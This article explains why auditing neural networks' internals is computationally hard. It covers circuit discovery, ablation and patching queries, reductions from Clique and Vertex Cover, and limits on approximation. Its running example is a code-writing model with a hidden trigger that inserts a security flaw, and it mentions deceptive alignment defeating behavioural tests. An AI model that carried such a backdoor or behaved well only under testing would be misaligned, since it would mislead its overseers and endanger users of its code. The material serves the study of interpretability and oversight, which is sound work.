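# How computational complexity limits audits of neural networks for hazardous internal mechanisms

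## What an audit of a network's internals asks, and how its difficulty is measured

An internal audit of a neural network examines its neurons and connections, as well as its outputs, for mechanisms that could cause harm. An auditor's questions are computational problems in which the input is a network and the answer is a set of neurons or a yes or no. Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, classifies such problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. For many of the auditor's questions, researchers have proved that no fast procedure is right on every network, provided that certain widely held conjectures are true.

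Suppose a company asks an outside auditor to examine a model that writes software. The auditor suspects that a group of neurons responds to a rare combination of details in a request, and that the model then inserts a security flaw into the code. Ordinary testing may never produce that combination. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. The usual safeguards work only on behaviour, and two of them, training on human ratings and adversarial testing, are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under training or testing for reasons that do not carry over to its later use. These limits motivate interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour.

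### Four tasks

The auditor's suspicion contains four separate tasks, and it is easy to run them together.

One audit task is to find the mechanism behind a behaviour. The auditor is given the model and a description of the behaviour, and must identify the neurons responsible. Researchers call this circuit discovery. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes it as the search for minimal subnetworks that implement a target behaviour, built from single neurons or larger components, depending on how finely the researcher divides the network.

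An audit can also try to confirm a mechanism that somebody has already proposed. The auditor receives a list of neurons and checks whether they do what the proposer claims. Because the auditor does not have to search for the neurons, this is a different problem from finding a mechanism and requires a different amount of computation.

Another task is to disable the mechanism by choosing neurons whose ablation (removal, or setting to zero) stops the flaw from appearing. Finding the mechanism does not guarantee success at disabling it. In a circuit with no superfluous neurons, removing any one neuron breaks the circuit when it runs alone, but the whole network may contain a second circuit for the same behaviour and still produce it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, therefore treat finding the neurons that suffice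 for a behaviour and finding the neurons whose ablation breaks it as separate problems.

Last, the auditor may have to show that no such mechanism exists. This fourth task is necessary for assurance based on verification, in which a developer claims that a model never inserts the flaw on any permitted request. A search that finds nothing shows that the mechanism is absent only if the search would have found it had it existed, and few searches come with that guarantee.

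### Networks, circuits and the reach of a query

Most theorems in this area concern the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a layered network in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called a bias and applies a simple function. The function is usually ReLU, the larger of zero and its input. In symbols,

$$h_i = \mathrm{relu}(h_{i-1}W_i + b_i), \qquad h_0 = x,$$

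where $x$ is the input, $W_i$ holds the weights into layer $i$ and $b_i$ holds its biases. The last layer applies a step function instead, which gives 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise. A neuron is one component of one layer $h_i$. A circuit, in the definition that Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, adopt, is a subset of the neurons together with the connections among them, and its size is the number of neurons. Today's language models are transformers, a more elaborate design, but transformers contain MLPs, so the results bear on any neuron-level search inside them.

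A toy network shows how a mechanism can hide. Give it 40 inputs, each 0 or 1, recording the presence or absence of 40 details in a request. A single hidden neuron computes

$$h = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{40} - 39),$$

which is 1 when every input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output neuron computes $\mathrm{step}(h-1)$. The network therefore outputs 1, which stands for the security flaw, on exactly one input out of $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion. An auditor who tries a million random inputs has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. Anyone who reads the weights sees the mechanism at once, of course, because there is only one hidden neuron to read. In a trained network the same condition could be spread over many layers and over thousands of neurons that also take part in harmless computations.

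If we delete the hidden neuron, the remaining network outputs 0 on every input, so it agrees with the full network on every input except the all-ones input. A circuit is sufficient for a set of inputs if, run alone, it gives the same output as the whole network on those inputs. The remaining neurons are therefore sufficient for any list of test inputs that omits the all-ones input, but not for all inputs. This is the difference between a local query, which concerns one input or a finite list, and a global query, which concerns every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues (2025) attribute some of what the field calls "interpretability illusions" to this difference, because a circuit can match the model on a dataset and fail to match it elsewhere.

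An audit query is a precise question about a network's internals or behaviour, with a defined input and correct answer. The 2024 paper by Adolfi and colleagues contains two. In the local query, an auditor is given an MLP, an input $x$ and a whole number $u$, and must decide whether some circuit of at most $u$ neurons produces the same output as the MLP on $x$. The global query drops $x$ and requires the same output on every possible input. Without the bound $u$, the answer to both would always be yes, because the whole network is a sufficient circuit of itself.

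### The complexity classes

Let $n$ be the size of the problem's input, which in an audit is roughly the length of the network's description. A problem is in P if some algorithm always solves it in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Running an MLP on one input and checking a proposed circuit against a finite list of inputs are both in P. To check the circuit, the auditor only has to run it and the network on each input and compare their outputs.

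NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes-answers have short, quickly checked proofs. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, illustrate it with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can take a long time but checking a full grid takes seconds. The local circuit query is in NP because someone who claims that twelve neurons suffice on input $x$ can name the twelve, and one run checks the claim. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Hardness and completeness are defined the same way for the other classes.

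A question is in coNP when its no-answers have short proofs. "Is every input safe?" is a natural example, because one unsafe input proves the answer is no, while a proof of yes has to cover every input. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives a narrower example, which asks whether fixing some of an input's features guarantees an MLP's decision whatever values the remaining features take. Even this question is coNP-complete.

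Σ2, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains questions of the form "does some object exist that works for every case?" The global circuit query has this form, with a circuit as the object and the possible inputs as the cases. The step up from NP affects which tools an auditor can use. An auditor can efficiently translate a local circuit query into satisfiability (SAT), the problem of whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Engineers have spent decades building SAT solvers that do well on many practical instances. Adolfi and colleagues note that the global query cannot be translated this way.

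The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, such as counting the inputs on which a model misbehaves. If all inputs are equally likely, dividing that count by the total number of inputs gives the probability of misbehaviour, which is the number a risk assessor would most like to have. Theorists believe #P is harder than Σ2.

All of these classes describe how the computation required grows with one number, $n$. Parameterized complexity separates out a second quantity, $k$, that may stay small in practice, such as the depth of the network or the size of the circuit sought. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time $f(k)\cdot n^c$, where $c$ is a constant and $f$ may grow arbitrarily fast. Suppose an auditor has a list of $k$ suspect neurons and wants to know whether removing any combination of them would change the output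 on $x$. Trying every combination takes $2^k$ runs, which is about a million for 20 suspects, however large the rest of the network is.

The class W[1] contains every fixed-parameter tractable problem and, theorists believe, others too. A problem is W[1]-hard for a parameter if it is at least as hard as everything in W[1]. If theorists are right that FPT ≠ W[1], no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable for that parameter. The standard example is Clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains $k$ points that are all joined to one another by lines. The obvious method tries every set of $k$ points, which takes about $n^k$ steps. For $k = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$, that is $10^{40}$ steps, whereas a fixed-parameter tractable running time such as $2^k\cdot n$ would be about ten million. The search for a small sufficient circuit is also W[1]-hard, with the size of the circuit as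 the parameter.

### What a reduction proves

Proofs that an audit query is hard use reductions, because trying out algorithms one at a time could not establish hardness. A reduction from Clique to the local circuit query is a fast procedure that converts any graph and any $k$ into an MLP, an input and a bound $u$, such that the MLP has a sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons exactly when the graph has a clique of size $k$. If an interpretability tool could answer the circuit query quickly on every network, anyone could solve Clique quickly by converting the graph and running the tool on the result. Since Clique is NP-complete, the tool would also give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. The reduction must convert the problem already known to be hard into the audit query, because a conversion the other way would not prove that the audit is hard.

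The conclusion applies to every method, including those not yet invented and those that involve human judgement, because the argument doesn't depend on how the method works. It also applies to methods that return the circuit itself and not just a yes or no, since a returned circuit also answers the yes-or-no question.

A reduction shows only that the problem is hard in the worst case, meaning that every fast method fails on some networks, including some that the reduction builds. A tool could still be fast and correct on the networks that training produces.

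The results are also conditional. NP-hardness excludes fast algorithms only if P ≠ NP, and W[1]-hardness excludes fixed-parameter algorithms only if FPT ≠ W[1]. P ≠ NP was still unproved in late November 2026. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe it, and even a proof that P = NP might not supply an algorithm fast enough to use. Aaronson, a leading complexity theorist, puts his own confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

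That figure had changed twice in a few weeks. It fell from 97% to 95% when Anthropic and OpenAI refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and rose to 96% when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. According to ETH, 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, requires time exponential in the number of variables $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$, with a proof formalized in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The result has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

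The refutation of ETH has a mixed theoretical effect on audits. NP-hardness results stand, because a running time can be well below exponential and still far above any fixed power of $n$. Bounds that assumed ETH have lost their premise. The refutation does not disprove the conjecture that FPT ≠ W[1], but it removes one argument for it. Adolfi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the conjecture had extensive theoretical and empirical support, and part of that support was that ETH implied it. The case for it now rests mainly on the long failure to find a fixed-parameter algorithm for Clique and related problems.

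### Certificates

A certificate is evidence that lets a second party check an answer quickly. It matters in an audit because the regulator or customer who reads the findings did not do the work and may not trust the auditor. If the auditor of the code-writing model finds a request that produces the security flaw, that request is the certificate, because anyone with access to the model can run it and see the flaw.

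A safe network may have no short proof that the flaw is absent, although some do. If the toy network's output neuron is changed from $\mathrm{step}(h-1)$ to $\mathrm{step}(h-2)$, the sum inside the step function is never above −1, because $h$ never exceeds 1, so no input sets off the flaw. This one-line argument covers all 1.1 trillion inputs. But if every safe network had a short, quickly checked proof that no input is unsafe, then NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. Assuming NP ≠ coNP is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, since NP and coNP could be equal even if P were smaller than both. The stronger assumption implies that some safe networks have no short proof of safety, which is a separate problem from search time, since a short proof that exists might still take centuries to find.

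The same obstacle arises in some tasks that do not look like proofs of absence. Confirming a circuit locally only requires running it on a list of inputs, but confirming it globally means showing that no input exists on which the circuit and the network differ. That can mean ruling out a single disagreement among a trillion inputs, as in the toy network. Naming the circuit is therefore not enough to certify a yes-answer to the global query. The difficulty can remain even when the inputs are known. The claim "No circuit of at most $u$ neurons is sufficient on $x$" concerns one input but covers every small subset of the neurons, and it too lacks short proofs in general unless NP = coNP.

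### From nervous systems to artificial networks

The first hardness results of this kind concerned neural circuits in animals. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, considered an experimenter who knows an animal's full wiring diagram, can silence or stimulate any set of neurons, and wants to know how the neurons cause a particular behaviour. A "degenerate circuit" is a set of neurons that can produce the behaviour with all others silenced, which corresponds to a sufficient circuit. A "vital set" shares at least one neuron with every degenerate circuit, so silencing it abolishes the behaviour. Finding a vital set is the form of the disabling task that leaves no spare circuit to take over. Ramaswamy posed six questions about these sets and reduced a known NP-complete problem to each.

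Ramaswamy concluded that, unless P = NP, no general procedure can answer any of the six questions with a sub-exponential number of experiments. This is too strong, because P ≠ NP excludes only procedures with a polynomial number of steps, not those with running times between polynomial and exponential. That gap is harder to dismiss now that ETH has been refuted. Ramaswamy's other argument does not depend on P ≠ NP. Most of the animals considered have more neurons than seconds in their lifetimes, so an experimenter could not run even one experiment per neuron. Auditors of artificial networks avoid this limit because they can copy the network and run it millions of times, but the reductions still apply to them.

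Barceló and colleagues studied trained models from the outside, by asking about input features. Their running example is a journal that uses an automated system to reject papers. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted, the smallest set of features that settled the decision, or the share of papers with certain features that the system accepts. They worked out the computational complexity of answering each question for decision diagrams (which generalize decision trees), perceptrons (which have no hidden layer), and MLPs.

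| Question about the input | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ features alter the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these features alone guarantee the decision? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Do some $k$ or fewer features guarantee it? | NP-complete | P | Σ2-complete |
| How many completions of a partial input does the model accept? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

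The MLP is never easier than the other two. The last row shows that even simple models can be hard to audit in some respects, since counting is intractable for a perceptron, which is a single weighted sum.

None of these questions concerned the neurons between input and output, which Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied in a 2024 paper for cognitive scientists. They were responding to a common intuition that artificial networks should be easy to reverse-engineer because, unlike brains, they are open to complete observation and intervention. They showed that two queries about circuits, one local and one global, are nevertheless NP-hard. An auditor with access to every weight doesn't have to measure them, but must still search for the circuit. The 2025 paper extended the analysis to many more queries, covering ablation, the replacement of neuron activations, redundancy and counting, and classified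 the global circuit query more precisely as Σ2-complete.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cites this result for the claim that circuit discovery is intractable "in its naive form". The qualification is fair, because Adolfi and colleagues also found that fast algorithms can answer other queries about circuits, including some closely related to the hard ones.

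## Finding a small circuit that explains a behaviour

Suppose the auditor of the code-writing model has found a request on which the model inserts the security flaw, and wants to know which neurons are responsible. A common way to make that question precise is to look for a small sufficient circuit, a few neurons that still produce the flaw when run alone on the same request. This search is NP-hard, even though it involves only one network and one input.

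### The exact problem

Adolfi and colleagues give the name Bounded Local Sufficient Circuit to the search version of the local query described earlier. Given an MLP $M$, an input $x$ and a bound $u$, the task is to return a circuit $C$ with at most $u$ neurons such that

$$C(x) = M(x),$$

or to report that no such circuit exists. To run $C$, the auditor deletes every other neuron, and a deleted neuron adds nothing to the sums in the next layer. The circuit must retain every input and output neuron of $M$, since otherwise it could not receive $x$ or give an output of the same form. The auditor therefore chooses only among the hidden neurons.

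The bound $u$ excludes the trivial answer of the whole network, but it has to be tight to be useful, because a circuit with nine tenths of the neurons would explain little more than the whole network does. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the preference for small circuits as a common convention, based on the view that they are easier to interpret. Small circuits are also more practical for an auditor, who can inspect twenty neurons by hand but not a million.

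The query explains a behaviour only if $x$ displays it. In the toy network with 40 inputs, the hidden neuron is indispensable only on the all-ones request, so the auditor needs that request before the query can identify the neuron.

A large number of candidate circuits does not by itself make circuit discovery hard. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons contains about $3\times 10^{41}$ different sets of 20, but problems with many candidates can still have fast solutions. Wareham (2022) illustrates this with the minimum spanning tree in *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks*, a paper on the design of robot teams. A spanning tree is a set of lines that joins all the points of a graph without forming a loop, and a minimum spanning tree has the smallest total length. Twenty points can have $2.6\times 10^{23}$ spanning trees, yet repeatedly adding the shortest remaining line that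 does not close a loop finds a minimum one. Circuit discovery might have had a similar shortcut, and only a proof can show that it does not.

### The reduction from Clique

Clique is the problem of deciding whether a graph has $k$ vertices (points) that are all joined to one another by edges (lines). Adolfi and colleagues convert each instance of this problem into a network with four layers. The connections listed below have weight 1, and all others have weight 0.

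| Layer | Neurons | Bias | Receives signals from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One | 0 | The input $x$ |
| Vertex | One for each vertex | 0 | The input neuron |
| Edge | One for each edge | −1 | The two vertex neurons at the ends of the edge |
| Output | One | $-\left(\frac{k(k-1)}{2}-1\right)$ | Every edge neuron |

The input is $x = 1$, and the bound on the circuit's size is

$$u = \frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2.$$

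This allows for the $k(k-1)/2$ edges of a clique, its $k$ vertices, and the input and output neurons. The output neuron gives 1 only if its sum is above zero. (The step function described earlier also gives 1 at exactly zero. With that version, a bias of $-k(k-1)/2$ has the same effect.)

Each edge neuron computes $\mathrm{relu}(a+b-1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the values of the vertex neurons for the two ends of its edge. An edge neuron in the circuit therefore outputs 1 if the circuit also contains both of those vertex neurons, and 0 if either is missing.

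Suppose a graph has five vertices, A to E, and six edges: AB, BC, AC, CD, DE and EA. The question is whether it has a clique of size $k = 3$, and it has exactly one, the triangle ABC. The network has $1 + 5 + 6 + 1 = 13$ neurons, the output bias is −2, and the requested circuit may have at most $3 + 3 + 2 = 8$ neurons. On the input 1, all five vertex neurons and all six edge neurons output 1. The output neuron's sum is $6 - 2 = 4$, so the network outputs 1, which the circuit must reproduce.

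The circuit for the triangle ABC keeps the input and output neurons, the vertex neurons A, B and C, and the edge neurons AB, BC and AC. All three edge neurons are active, so the output neuron's sum is $3 - 2 = 1$ and the output is 1.

No other set of eight neurons works. Two of the eight must be the input and output neurons, and there are 462 ways to choose the other six from the eleven hidden neurons. The output neuron needs at least three active edge neurons, so the six can include at most three vertex neurons. Two vertices can have only one edge between them, and three vertices can have three edges among them only if they form a triangle. The six hidden neurons must therefore be the vertices and edges of a triangle, and ABC is the only triangle in the graph. For example, if the circuit contains the vertices A, C and D and the edges AC, CD and DE, the neuron for DE stays at 0 because E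 is missing. The output neuron's sum is then $2 - 2 = 0$, so the circuit outputs 0.

The general proof has the same two parts. If the graph has a clique of size $k$, the neurons for its vertices and edges, together with the input and output neurons, total exactly $u$. The output sum is 1, so this circuit is sufficient. Conversely, suppose some circuit of at most $u$ neurons is sufficient. It needs at least $k(k-1)/2$ active edge neurons. Since $j$ vertices have at most $j(j-1)/2$ edges among them, it also needs at least $k$ vertex neurons. More of either would exceed $u$, so the circuit contains exactly $k$ vertices with an edge between every pair, which is a clique. If the graph has fewer than $k(k-1)/2$ edges, the full network outputs 0 and this argument fails, but such a graph has no clique of size $k$, so the conversion can reject it immediately.

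The conversion is fast because it adds one neuron for each vertex and edge, so the circuit problem is NP-hard. The resulting network has depth four for every graph, so the problem remains hard even for shallow networks. Each clique of size $k$ corresponds to exactly one circuit, which makes the reduction useful for counting as well. The global version is also NP-hard, because the network has only two possible inputs and the clique circuit gives the correct output on both.

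### What the difficulty consists of

The network in this proof outputs 1 when its input is 1 and 0 when its input is 0, so a single wire could replace it. Its connection weights are all 0 or 1. The auditor knows exactly what the network computes and can read how, but finding the smallest sufficient circuit is still NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that the properties of the input are unimportant and that the hardness comes from choosing one subset of neurons among exponentially many. More test data or a better description of the behaviour would not remove this difficulty.

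The same transparency limits what we can conclude from the theorem about understanding a network. In the 13-neuron example, all six edge neurons contribute equally to the output, and the triangle stands out only because it reaches the threshold with the fewest neurons. Someone who reported that "the output is 1 when at least three edge neurons are active" would have explained the network well without finding any triangle. The theorem is about the smallest sufficient circuit, so it applies to an auditor only to the extent that the auditor needs that circuit or one of a stated size.

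Researchers already use fast methods to find circuits, but these can miss the smallest one. An algorithm that Conmy and colleagues proposed in 2023, which Adolfi and colleagues discuss, removes one component at a time as long as the behaviour barely changes. Suppose a version of it starts on the 13-neuron network by deleting vertex B. The edge neurons AB and BC fall to 0, four others stay active, and the output is still 1. Deleting another vertex would leave only two active edge neurons and change the output, so A, C, D and E all stay. The algorithm can still delete AB, BC and one of the four active edge neurons, and then it stops with nine neurons. This circuit is minimal, meaning that no smaller circuit inside it works, but the minimum circuit in the network has eight neurons. The algorithm would have found the triangle if it had started by deleting D and E. On large graphs, no fast rule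 for choosing the order always leads to the smallest circuit unless P = NP.

More recent methods have the same limitation. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, which estimates a matrix of connections among a language model's neurons and infers the circuit from that matrix. The computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of model locations the researcher examines. This is manageable, but because the growth is polynomial, CircuitLasso cannot find the smallest sufficient circuit of every network unless P = NP.

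### Using solvers

The yes-or-no version of the problem is in NP as well as NP-hard, so it is NP-complete, and an auditor can translate it into SAT and hand it to a solver. For the 13-neuron network, the translation is short. Give each of the eleven hidden neurons a variable that is true if the circuit keeps it, and give each edge a further variable that is true only if its neuron is active. The formula then has three kinds of condition:

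- if an edge is active, the circuit keeps its edge neuron and both of its vertex neurons;
- at least three edges are active;
- the circuit keeps at most six hidden neurons.

A solver would report that the formula is satisfiable and return the triangle. If the limit were five hidden neurons, it would report that no solution exists. To find the smallest circuit, the auditor can repeat the query with different values of $u$, halving the range of possible sizes each time. About twenty queries are enough for a network with a million neurons.

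The formula for a trained network is much longer because the weights are not just 0 and 1, so it has to reproduce the arithmetic of every weighted sum, digit by digit. A single layer that connects 4,096 neurons to 16,384 others has about 67 million weights, and each needs many clauses. The formula's length is still polynomial in the size of the network, as the theory requires, but it can be far too long for a solver to handle. Even a short formula may take a solver exponential time, because SAT is NP-complete.

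Hadad and colleagues apply a related approach to small vision networks. They use what they call blocking sets, which are groups of components that no working circuit can leave out entirely. In the 13-neuron network, A and C form a blocking set, because without them only the edge DE can be active. A minimum hitting set is the smallest set of components that contains at least one member of every blocking set. Every working circuit also contains at least one member of each, so the minimum hitting set can never be larger than the smallest working circuit.

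Their algorithm first removes components singly, then in pairs, then in threes, and records each group whose removal breaks the behaviour. A solver called RC2 then finds the minimum hitting set for the recorded groups. (RC2 handles MaxSAT, a version of SAT where the goal is to find the best assignment when not every condition can hold.) If the hitting set works as a circuit, it is the smallest one. Otherwise, its size is a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, and the algorithm goes on to larger groups. The method assumes that adding neurons to a working circuit never breaks it. The clique network has no negative weights, so the assumption holds for it on the input 1, but in general an added neuron with a negative outgoing weight can change the output. Hadad and colleagues make the assumption hold by setting stricter conditions on what counts as a working circuit.

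The experiments stopped at groups of three. In some runs, a simple one-at-a-time search found a circuit whose size matched the lower bound, which proved that it was the smallest possible. An auditor can therefore sometimes solve the exact problem despite its worst-case hardness. However, the networks were small and the checks were slow. When a verification program checked each deletion over a whole region of inputs, the one-at-a-time search took about ten minutes to find circuits averaging 16 neurons in a network that reads handwritten digits, and about fifty minutes to find circuits averaging 19 filters in a network that classifies small colour photographs. The hitting-set method was the slowest of the three methods compared. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 170 billion groups of three, so testing them all is realistic only when the network is small or the researcher divides it into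 large components.

### Approximate answers

The optimization version of the problem asks for the smallest sufficient circuit. Adolfi and colleagues report that, given certain assumptions, it admits none of the five kinds of approximation they consider. This matters because a circuit with a few extra neurons would serve an auditor almost as well as the smallest one, and a tool that is occasionally wrong might too.

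| Kind of approximation | What the algorithm guarantees | No such algorithm exists if |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | A circuit at most $c$ neurons larger than the smallest, for some fixed $c$ | P ≠ NP |
| Multiplicative scheme | A circuit within any chosen percentage of the smallest, in polynomial time for each percentage | P ≠ NP |
| Rarely wrong | Polynomial time always; wrong answers on only a small number of inputs | P ≠ NP |
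| Probably right | Polynomial time always; a high probability of the right answer on every input | P ≠ NP and P = BPP |
| Probably fast | The right answer always; a high probability of polynomial time | P ≠ NP and P = BPP |

Adolfi and colleagues cannot use the clique network to establish the results about size, because in that network any $k(k-1)/2$ edges and their end points give a sufficient circuit at most three times as large as the smallest. They instead use Vertex Cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. They build a five-layer network whose smallest sufficient circuit is meant to correspond to the smallest vertex cover.

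Their proof assumes that a neuron cut off from the input outputs 0, but the usual formula for an MLP doesn't guarantee this. Some neurons in their network have a bias of 1 and output 1 even with no incoming signal, so a circuit could omit every vertex neuron and still give the right output. A simpler network supports the same conclusion without that assumption. Its input neuron feeds one neuron for each vertex, and it has one output neuron for each edge, which receives signals from the two vertex neurons at the edge's ends. All biases are 0. On the input 1, every output is 1. A circuit has to keep all the output neurons, so the only choice is which vertex neurons to keep. An output remains 1 exactly when the circuit keeps at least one end of its edge, so a circuit is sufficient exactly when its vertex neurons form a vertex cover. For the graph with vertices A to E, the smallest cover has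 three vertices, such as A, C and D, so the smallest sufficient circuit has $1 + 3 + 6 = 10$ of the network's 12 neurons.

A fast tool that always came within ten neurons of the smallest circuit could be used to find a smallest vertex cover of any graph quickly, which is an NP-hard problem. Someone could make eleven separate copies of the graph, convert them into one network and run the tool. The resulting circuit would give a vertex cover of the eleven copies with at most ten more vertices than necessary, so the cover of at least one copy would be as small as possible. The tool therefore cannot exist unless P = NP, and the same argument works for any fixed number in place of ten.

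A multiplicative approximation scheme would let the auditor choose how close to the smallest size the circuit must be, say within 10% or 1%. Greater accuracy would take longer, but the running time would still be polynomial. To rule out such a scheme, consider graphs in which no vertex has more than $B$ edges. If the smallest cover has $k$ vertices, the graph has at most $Bk$ edges, so the smallest circuit has at most $1 + k + Bk \le (B+2)k$ neurons. A circuit that is 1% too large therefore contains at most $0.01(B+2)k$ surplus vertices and gives a cover that is at most $(B+2)$% too large. The scheme could thus approximate the smallest cover to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time, which has been proved impossible for some fixed $B$ unless P = NP.

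For networks with several outputs, a change to the construction shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sufficient circuit within a constant factor of the smallest size, such as twice that size. The change replaces each vertex neuron with a long chain of neurons and lets each output receive signals from any number of chains instead of two. A circuit must keep a whole chain for its signal to get through, so the size of a sufficient circuit depends almost entirely on how many chains it keeps. Choosing as few chains as possible is the minimum hitting set problem, which is known to have the same limit on approximation.

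For the three probabilistic kinds of approximation, Adolfi and colleagues rely on an argument that Wareham made about robot teams. The argument requires only that a problem be NP-hard, so it applies directly to NP-hard circuit problems. It concerns whether an answer is correct, not how close a circuit is to the smallest possible size.

An algorithm is rarely wrong if the number of inputs of size $n$ on which it fails never exceeds some fixed power of $n$. An NP-hard problem can have a polynomial-time algorithm of this kind only if P = NP. This restriction is weak because the number of inputs grows exponentially with $n$. A tool that failed on one network in a billion would eventually make more errors than any fixed power of $n$, so the theorem does not rule out such a tool, which many auditors would be glad to have.

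An algorithm that is probably right makes random choices as it runs, and it must have a high probability of success on every network. A success rate of two thirds is enough in principle, because running the algorithm 101 times and taking the majority answer to a yes-or-no query reduces the chance of error to below half a per cent. Wareham notes that this kind includes evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by random variation and selection. The class BPP contains the yes-or-no problems that such randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that P = BPP, which would mean that randomness never makes an intractable problem tractable. If they are right, a polynomial-time algorithm of this kind for the circuit query would imply P = NP.

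An algorithm that is probably fast never gives a wrong answer but occasionally runs for a very long time. Every yes-or-no problem with such an algorithm is also in BPP, because the auditor can stop a slow run and guess. The same two assumptions therefore rule out this kind of algorithm too.

None of the five kinds describes a tool that works well on the networks auditors usually encounter but badly on others. Ruling out such a tool would take a theory of hardness on typical inputs, and *Average-Case Complexity* describes the foundations of that theory. To apply it to circuit discovery, researchers would first have to describe the distribution of trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues leave that analysis to future work.

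## Finding the neurons whose removal or replacement changes a behaviour

An auditor who has found a sufficient circuit for the security flaw cannot be sure that removing that circuit will disable the flaw, because the model may contain a second circuit that produces it. Adolfi and colleagues define four other queries for finding what to change (circuit ablation, circuit clamping, circuit patching and necessary circuit) and prove that all four are NP-hard.

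### Ablation, clamping and patching

In circuit ablation, the auditor has an MLP $M$, an input $x$ and a bound $u$, and looks for a set $S$ of at most $u$ neurons such that

$$(M\setminus S)(x) \neq M(x),$$

where $M\setminus S$ is the network without $S$. The auditor chooses only among hidden neurons, here and in the other three queries, since deleting the input or output neuron would be a trivial answer. If $x$ is a request that sets off the flaw, a solution breaks the harmful output on that request. The query only requires the output to change, however, so a model that writes code could replace one flaw with another.

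The query also does not measure what else the removal damages. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this damage in five language models on six tasks. They used an attribution method to find the attention heads and whole MLP blocks that mattered for each task, then zeroed them. Accuracy on a task fell by only 0.7 percentage points more when they zeroed that task's components than when they zeroed another task's. Sets of single neurons were much more specific to their task.

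Circuit clamping fixes the chosen neurons at a value $r$. Ablation is the special case $r = 0$, since a neuron held at 0 adds nothing to the next layer. Other values let the auditor switch a suspected mechanism on. In the toy network with 40 inputs, clamping the hidden neuron at 1 makes the network output the flaw on every request. An auditor who suspects that neuron can therefore show what it does without knowing the one request that activates it.

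Circuit patching replaces neurons' values with the values they take on a second input. Suppose the model $M$ writes safe code on a request $y$ and inserts the flaw on every request in a list $X$. The auditor looks for a set of at most $k$ neurons such that, for every $x$ in $X$, running the model on $x$ with those neurons set to their values on $y$ produces the output $M(y)$. A solution makes the model produce a chosen output, whereas ablation only changes the current one.

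The global versions of these queries require the same effect on every input, which auditors rarely want. Global ablation would reverse every answer of a yes-or-no network, stopping the flaw where it occurs but introducing it everywhere else. Global patching would make the network give the same answer to every input. A more useful query would be to find neurons whose ablation or patching changes the output only where the flaw appears, but Adolfi and colleagues do not classify it.

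### Why ablation can leave a route open

Suppose a network has three hidden neurons, A, B and C, each of which outputs 1 on the request $x$. The output neuron computes $A + B - C$ and, as in the clique network, outputs 1 only if the sum is above zero. On $x$ the sum is 1, so the network inserts the flaw. Removing A lowers the sum to 0 and the network no longer inserts the flaw, so A alone is a solution to the ablation query.

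However, B can still produce the flaw. It gives a sum of 1 when run alone, and only C prevents the flaw when both are present. If a developer later prunes C to save computation, or further training weakens C, the flaw returns.

A necessary circuit closes this gap. It is a set of at most $k$ neurons that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. Ramaswamy called this a vital set. In the example, the sufficient sets of hidden neurons are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and {A, B, C}, so the smallest necessary circuit is {A, B}. With both neurons removed, no combination of the remaining neurons produces the flaw on $x$. An auditor would search for a necessary circuit to block every route by which the network can produce a harmful output.

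Every necessary circuit also answers the ablation query, because the neurons left after its removal cannot be sufficient. An answer to the ablation query can fail to be a necessary circuit only if adding neurons to a working circuit can break it, as adding C to {B} does. Hadad and colleagues rule this out by setting stricter conditions on what counts as a working circuit. A single test of the network without $S$ then shows whether $S$ is one of their blocking sets, which meet every working circuit. Without such conditions, one run still confirms an ablation, but confirming a necessary circuit means ruling out every subset of the remaining neurons, and a hundred neurons have about $10^{30}$ subsets.

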